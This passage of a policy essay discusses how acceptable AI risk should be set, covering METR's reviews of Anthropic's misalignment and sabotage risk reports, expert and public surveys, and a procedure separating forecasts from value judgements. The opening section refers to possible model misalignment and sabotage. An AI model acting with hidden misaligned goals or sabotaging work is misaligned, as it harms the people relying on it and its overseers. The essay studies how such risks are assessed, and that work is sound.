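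METR reviewed the misalignment claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's efforts to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

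Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, a more capable successor trained in the same way may be safe too. But if it is safe because it is too weak to do much damage, that reason will stop applying as models improve. A forecast of the next model's risk, assuming the same safeguards, would have distinguished the two cases.

METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted a rating of "very low but not negligible" for an earlier model but found several of the supporting claims weak. In both reviews, METR's agreement about the size of the risk did not imply that Anthropic was entitled to take it. An evaluator can check a developer's estimate of a risk but has no special authority to decide whether the developer may take it.

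A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The threshold can be met while the risk of catastrophe is low, because it marks the point at which the company has said it will take more care. A sensible company would set that point well below the level of danger it considers unacceptable.

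The October review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and because the company could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. It did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the company's review. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there is a more basic obstacle: companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

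### Scientific bodies without a verdict

Two international bodies assess the evidence on AI for governments, and neither says how much risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. It found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, and it reviews the evidence on how well such measures work. It does not recommend policies, so it leaves open whether the companies have set their thresholds at the right level.

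The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members do not represent their governments. The Assembly asked them for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and excluded military uses of AI from their work. The panel presents its findings to governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026.

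Both mandates follow the IPCC's rule. In climate policy, governments then chose a temperature goal of 2°C, however roughly, but they have not agreed on an equivalent for AI. The scientists leave the value question to others, and nobody with a public mandate answers it, so the companies' own thresholds apply by default, much as an old rule on field studies still governs pesticides and bees.

### What the public says it would accept

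In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that means developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, polled 2,000 American adults later that year. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. In a British survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm.

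These polls are decent evidence that few people want to leave the matter to the companies, but much weaker evidence about where a limit should be. The Gallup question mentions slower progress as a downside, but doesn't specify how much slower progress would be or how much safer AI would become. Someone who would accept a year's delay to halve the risk of a disaster would give the same answer as someone who would accept 20 years' delay to reduce it slightly. Asking people for weights without giving the range of possible outcomes has the same problem.

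"Proven safe" is just as vague. One person may mean a one in a million chance of disaster and another one in a hundred. The public, like the researchers who told AI Impacts how fast they wanted AI to progress, may also be answering partly with forecasts.

The British question avoids most of this because it is about who should hold a power, which no forecast could settle. The answers give the regulator a mandate, but no guidance on when to use it. Asking people directly for an acceptable level of risk may not fill that gap, because people who would pay similar amounts to save 2,000 birds or 200,000 may also give similar answers about a risk of one in 10,000 and one in a million. A poll can show that most people would reject a 10% chance of catastrophe, but it probably can't establish whether a regulator should set the limit at 0.1% or 0.01%.

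### Knowing the systems and bearing the risk

The best argument for letting developers set the limit on acceptable risk is that nobody else understands the systems well enough. Developers see unreleased models and failed safeguards months before outsiders do. If a legislature had written a capability test into law in 2024, every model might pass it now. Thresholds also have to be measurable, as the EU found with bees, and the people who run the tests know best what those tests can detect.

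Amodei adds a strategic argument, the "race to the top". In the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says that a company that builds AI responsibly can raise standards across the industry, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. In a hypothetical case, the existing companies together pose a 10% risk of disaster. If a more careful company joins them, adds an independent 2% risk and leads the others to reduce theirs to 6%, the total falls to just under 8%. But if they reduce theirs only to 9%, the total rises to nearly 11%. The argument therefore depends on a factual estimate of the company's influence, and the company making that estimate earns a great deal of money if the answer is favourable.

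So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. So8res has no confident answer but thinks a company in that position has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to leave it no choice. Evidence that the total risk had fallen to 8% would not fully answer the objection, because the people exposed to the company's 2% risk never agreed to it.

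Outsiders should have a say because even an honest, well-informed developer may accept more risk than is good for society. Suppose a release would earn a developer $1 billion and bring everyone else benefits worth $3 billion, but might cause a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The developer can't lose more than it owns, say $100 billion. If it considers only its own money, it will go ahead as long as the chance of disaster is below 1%. For society, the total benefit exceeds the expected cost only if the chance is below 0.4%. The developer and a regulator could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to accept a risk between 0.4% and 1%.

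A developer can also accept less risk than society should. If a medical model would earn its developer $100 million but bring patients $20 billion of benefits, the developer would accept at most a 0.1% risk, while society should accept up to about 2%. So letting the people who bear the risk set the limit does not always make it stricter.

Competition probably pushes towards too much risk. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that it leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Cotra expects that standards written with the help of outside scientists would strike a very different balance between safety and speed, because these scientists would suffer from a catastrophe but gain far less than company employees do from going faster. However, scientists are a small and unusual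 part of the public, and a patient waiting for a new drug might prefer yet another balance.

Developers' knowledge gives them a strong claim to propose the tests and report the results, but not the right to set the risk limit for everyone else. A public authority has a better claim to set it, although a national authority represents only some of the people exposed and will depend on developers for much of its evidence. Suppose the authority sets the limit at 0.4%, and a developer reports a best estimate of 0.3% with a plausible range from 0.1% to 2%. The model meets the limit on the best estimate but exceeds it at the top of the range. Unless the authority has said in advance which figure counts, the developer will end up making that value judgement.

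## Designing an AI risk elicitation that keeps the two apart

A public authority needs both forecasts and value judgements to limit AI risk. It can get them by combining methods that other regulators have used for reactors, pesticides and waste sites.

### The procedure

1. Name the decision: who will make it, by when, and between which options.
2. List the outcomes that matter, together with the people the decision affects.
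3. Write each outcome as an event that somebody could observe, with a date and resolution criteria (rules written in advance that say what would count as the event having happened).
4. State which policy forecasters should assume, and ask for a separate forecast under each option.
5. Ask experts for probability distributions, with reasons.
6. Show stakeholders the range of possible results, then ask for their weights and acceptable-risk thresholds.
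7. Combine the answers and test which disagreements would change the choice.
8. Take the results back to both groups, who may revise their answers or suggest new options.

The design starts with the decision because it determines which forecasts are useful. A government choosing between two rules for releasing AI models doesn't need a forecast of the risk of extinction by 2100 unless one of the rules would change that risk.

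Resolution criteria are hard to write. In spring 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. The rule was clear, but someone who wanted to know whether governments would intervene at all might have preferred a different rule.

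The policy that experts assume can change their forecasts substantially. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, experts who had raised their estimates of biological risk because of AI lowered them to near the baseline when they assumed mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and safeguards on the models. If a question doesn't state the policy, experts may differ on whether they assume such measures.

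Conditional forecasts can also give a misleading picture of a policy's effects. Suppose forecasters think a government will license AI models only in response to a serious attack. They will then expect more attacks in a world with licensing than in one without, even if they think licensing prevents attacks. The organiser can avoid this by telling them to assume that the government adopts licensing on a fixed date, for reasons unrelated to new evidence of danger.

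### Three questions rewritten

The AI Impacts survey asked about "extremely bad" outcomes and about levels of concern, and the MIT study asked about responsibility. This is one way to split each of those questions:

| Original question | Factual questions | Value question |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is an "extremely bad" outcome? | What is the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, at some point before 2050? What is the chance that in 2050 voters in most of today's democracies can no longer remove their governments? | What chance of the second outcome would you accept to avoid a 1% chance of the first? |
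| How much concern do AI-assisted cyberattacks deserve? | If the rules stay as they are, how many cyberattacks in 2028 will stop at least ten of the country's hospitals from admitting emergency patients for 24 hours? | How many months should the public wait for new AI models to prevent one such attack? |
| How responsible are cloud-computing providers for misuse? | If providers had to check customers' identities from January 2028, how many of these attacks would that prevent in the first year, and what would the checks cost? | Should the law require the checks at that price, and who should pay? |

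Gita and Hugo, who expected the same future but rated it differently, would now give the same answers in the middle column and different answers in the right column. Respondents can also say that cloud providers could prevent many attacks but shouldn't have to pay to do so.

The rewritten questions cover only two outcomes, whereas "extremely bad" includes futures that nobody has thought to describe. An organiser should therefore also ask experts to name any outcome missing from the list and estimate its probability.

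### From answers to a decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. A government must decide whether to give hospitals early access to new AI models with strong hacking abilities, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their systems before criminals can use the same models. It could allow immediate public release, or give hospitals a head start of three or twelve months. Patients, hospital managers and small software firms agree that the two most important outcomes are hospital shutdowns, as defined in the table above, and how long the public waits for new models.

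The experts agree on what will happen without a head start but split into two equal camps over how quickly hospitals would make repairs.

| Option | Expected shutdowns if repairs are quick | Expected shutdowns if repairs are slow | Public wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 6 | 6 | None |
| Short head start | 3 | 5.5 | 3 months |
| Long head start | 2 | 5 | 12 months |

The stakeholders see these ranges and say how long a wait they would accept to prevent one shutdown. This is the same information that swing weighting produces, expressed as a trade-off. The patients would accept five months, the managers three, and the software firms half a month. If every shutdown matters equally and so does every month, the analyst can compare the options with

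loss = months of waiting + v × expected shutdowns

where v is the wait that a group would accept to prevent one shutdown.

If repairs are quick, the short head start prevents three shutdowns for three months of waiting, or one month per shutdown. The patients and managers want it, but the firms don't. Nobody wants the long head start, which adds nine more months of waiting and prevents only one more shutdown. If repairs are slow, the short head start prevents only half a shutdown, or six months of waiting per shutdown prevented. Even the patients consider that too much, so all three groups prefer immediate release.

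The difference between the patients' five months and the managers' three therefore never affects the choice, and they can stop arguing about it. The dispute over repairs does affect the choice, and the government could investigate it with a trial, giving a few hospitals early access and counting the repairs. If the government had to decide at once and thought each camp equally likely to be right, the short head start would work out to about 1.7 months per shutdown prevented. The patients and managers would still want the head start, but the trial might change their minds.

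The patients also set an acceptable-risk threshold. They reject any option with more than a 2% chance of shutting down every hospital in the country for a week. The experts put that chance at 1% or less under all three options, so the threshold doesn't rule any of them out. If the experts had forecast 3% for immediate release, the patients would have rejected it, whatever they thought about waiting.

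When the results go back to both groups, the experts in the second camp explain that hospitals would be slow because they lack technical staff. A manager suggests sending repair teams along with the models. Both camps now expect about three shutdowns with the short head start, so their dispute no longer matters. The firms still object, and because the teams cost money, the government has to ask a new value question.

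### What LEAP separates

LEAP covers the factual half of the procedure well. It surveys AI experts, about 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the American public, and collects their written reasons along with their forecasts. In its ninth survey, in May and June 2026, it asked for some forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030, a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

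| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

People will be able to look up the FBI figure. For its question about democracy, the institute used the Economist Intelligence Unit's published index, which classifies countries as authoritarian or not, so forecasters didn't have to supply their own definitions. People who distrust the index can at least see what they disagree with.

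Some value judgements remain in the thresholds. Another question asked for the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Like the MIT scale, this equates deaths with money, here at $2 billion a death. Separate questions for deaths and damage would avoid that. The scenarios also describe how fast AI advances but not how governments respond, so the forecasts can't be used to tell which rule would help.

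LEAP still includes some mixed questions. In its eighth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall impact on the US over 20 years. In the ninth survey, the public gave a 35% chance of the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62%, so a higher forecast of disaster can't explain the public's gloomier view. That view must come from something else, such as other harms, smaller expected benefits or different values. The tenth survey covered forecasts of AI's benefits and how much people value AI.

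### Estimating cyber risk one step at a time

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used something close to the nuclear regulators' chain of failures. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, they calculated

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

and split the chance of success into the steps of an attack. They asked 43 cybersecurity experts to help with one of the models, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and nine agreed.

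Each expert gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they were that the true value fell within that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. Experts estimated each factor for an AI that could solve a particular hacking task, then for AIs that could solve progressively harder ones. When a newer model comes out, an analyst can therefore look up the estimates for its level of ability. Experts also had to assume that attackers could get around any safeguards, so the results don't measure how much safeguards help.

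The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. They hope that publishing the numbers will show experts exactly where they disagree.

One model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give up to 50 sets of estimates, which took weeks or months of part-time work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that few people know both AI and the field where the harm would occur. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts for the other eight attacks. On the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up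 to 70% lower. These quantities are multiplied together, so if the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low.

The unit used to measure harm is also a choice. The models use dollars, so a ransomware attack that delays surgery counts only for its financial cost. A panel of patients could not correct that by changing a weight, because the models have no separate figure for harm to patients.

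### Comparing experts with the public

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked the same questions of 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant rated 15 short scenarios from a pool of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs", on how likely the scenario was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative "assuming this development comes true". That assumption keeps the value question separate from the forecast.

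| Average rating (−100 to +100) | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Brauner and colleagues then worked out statistically how much each group's overall judgement depended on risk and on benefit:

- experts: value = −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit
- public: value = −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

In judging AI's overall value, the experts weighted benefit about three times as heavily as risk, and the public about twice as heavily. This difference, which Brauner and colleagues emphasise, explains almost none of the gap between the two groups' overall value ratings. Putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' formula gives an overall value of about −20, which is the rating the public actually gave. So the two groups differ mainly in how risky and useful they think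 AI will be, and a campaign to change how people weigh risk against benefit would not address most of the disagreement.

It is unclear how much of that difference is factual, because "high risk" mixes factual and value judgments. The public's ratings of risk and benefit were also strongly negatively correlated (−0.64, compared with −0.30 for experts), which might mean that many people were expressing a general feeling about AI in both answers. Nobody asked participants what trade-off they would accept, so the weights describe a statistical pattern, not a considered choice. The rewritten questions above would have taken more time per scenario, which would have added up to a lot over 71 scenarios.

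### Scoring the forecasts

People can score a forecast of a defined event, but they will never be able to score the answers of the 57.5% of experts who expected a "positive" impact. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64.

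The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, her expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is lowest when she reports what she believes. For rare events, though, the penalty for exaggerating is tiny. An expert who believes 2% and reports 6% makes her expected score worse by only 0.0016, so organisers can't rely on scoring alone to keep safety margins out of estimates of catastrophe.

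In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own for LEAP, with what had happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives these examples among others:

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: best AI score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
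| Todd: best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers in December 2024: when AI will solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

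Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. However, he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. A good record of predicting capabilities is therefore weak evidence that someone can predict their consequences, including harmful ones.

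Concrete predictions can also overestimate the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a scenario of very rapid progress that their group had published in 2025. They estimated that, by early 2026, measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised the estimate to about 75%. One miss doesn't prove much either way. Forecasters also expected too much progress on one benchmark in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggested that this miss might have been chance.

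Scores are most useful when the forecasts are conditional. LEAP's experts put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. If those are the only two scenarios, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the overall risk at 1.8%. If Todd's review leads her to raise that chance to 60%, her estimate of the overall risk rises to 3.4%. She can make that correction without running the survey again or changing anyone's judgement of how bad the catastrophe would be.

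### Outcomes that resist a definition

A hospital shutdown is easy to define, but many people worry about something vaguer, such as losing control over their own lives as AI systems make more of their decisions. The National Academies acknowledged in a 1996 book that there is no valid way to quantify some important elements of risk.

An organiser can ask for forecasts of several partial measures. For lost autonomy, these might be the share of benefit claims that a human official reviews, how often people succeed in overturning an automated decision, and how many say in surveys that they could refuse an AI system's advice at work. If the forecasts show autonomy rising on some measures and falling on others, stakeholders can say which measure comes closest to what they fear.

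Another approach is to let a panel judge later whether the outcome has happened. In LEAP, for example, panellists estimate the chance that most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. This handles vague concepts better than a single statistic does, but it makes the forecast partly about other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after critics found an error in the framing of one such question (see the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*). Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, so her answer of 20% is not her probability of rapid progress.

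The decision-maker should receive, alongside the numbers, a written description of whatever was not measured. Otherwise, a procedure limited to observable events will systematically give too much weight to harms that are easy to count.

### Letting the two groups talk

The procedure separates questions, but it should not separate people as strictly. A nurse may know that her hospital can run on paper records for two days but not ten, a fact the forecasters need. An AI researcher is also a citizen with views about acceptable risk. The organiser can pass the nurse's claim to the experts to check, and can ask the researcher the value questions too, as long as his answers count no more than anyone else's.

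*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 book by a committee of the US National Research Council, made a broader version of this argument. The committee wrote it partly to correct the idea that experts should finish analysing a risk before anyone else discusses it. The committee wanted analysis, which uses systematic methods to answer factual questions, to alternate with deliberation, in which people exchange views and try to persuade each other. It thought both were useful at every stage, including the first, which is deciding what the problem is.

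One of its chapters, *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, shows why that first stage matters. Chlorine kills germs in drinking water but also creates chemicals that can cause cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency had treated this as a choice between two risks, and planned to limit the chemicals. Some members of a negotiating committee replied that cleaner water sources would need less chlorine. Experts reported that this would help but wouldn't be enough. The members never agreed on what the problem was, but they did agree on what a good solution should achieve, and they proposed rules both to limit the chemicals and to protect water sources. If the agency had asked only for weights on the two original risks, nobody could have suggested protecting water sources. An AI survey that asks how fast companies should release a model similarly leaves out the views of people who think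 a public body should build it, or that nobody should.

When California ranked environmental risks, it put the technical experts and the people concerned with social questions on separate committees, which were to meet only near the end. Critics warned that the experts might overlook how unequally the risks fell on different groups. The state let the committees talk earlier, and the experts then paid more attention to inequality. The gain didn't last, because opponents argued that such concerns were unscientific and the governor distanced himself from the results.

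A Florida power company had more success with weights. In 1989 its staff and an outside advisory group of community leaders separately weighted the criteria for siting a new power station. Each group then saw the other's weights, and the staff moved theirs closer to the advisers'. The company narrowed 172 possible areas to one preferred site and two alternatives. The committee warned that few people had carefully evaluated cases like these, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what works.

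Alternating makes it harder to tell facts from values afterwards. If an expert lowers her forecast after meeting worried patients or an impatient minister, she may have learned something or given in to pressure. The best protection is to record every forecast before and after the meeting, with a reason for each change, and to accept only new evidence as a reason. Stakeholders can change their weights for any reason.

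The process also takes time. The committee accepted that wider discussion could add expense and confusion, and could help people who wanted to delay a decision. But it argued that leaving out what people care about often costs more, because they then challenge the analysis in court when their real complaint is about something it didn't cover. *Understanding Risk* recommends the full process only for major decisions. For routine ones, an agency can agree on a standard procedure once and review it periodically.

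The delay is more serious for AI because developers may replace a model before a panel has finished discussing it. But answers to value questions probably go out of date more slowly than forecasts. How long patients would be willing to wait for care to prevent a hospital shutdown probably won't change much in a year, while forecasts of the number of shutdowns may need updating every few months. A government could therefore hold the long public discussion in advance, publish the resulting trade-offs and thresholds, and apply them to the forecasts for each new model.
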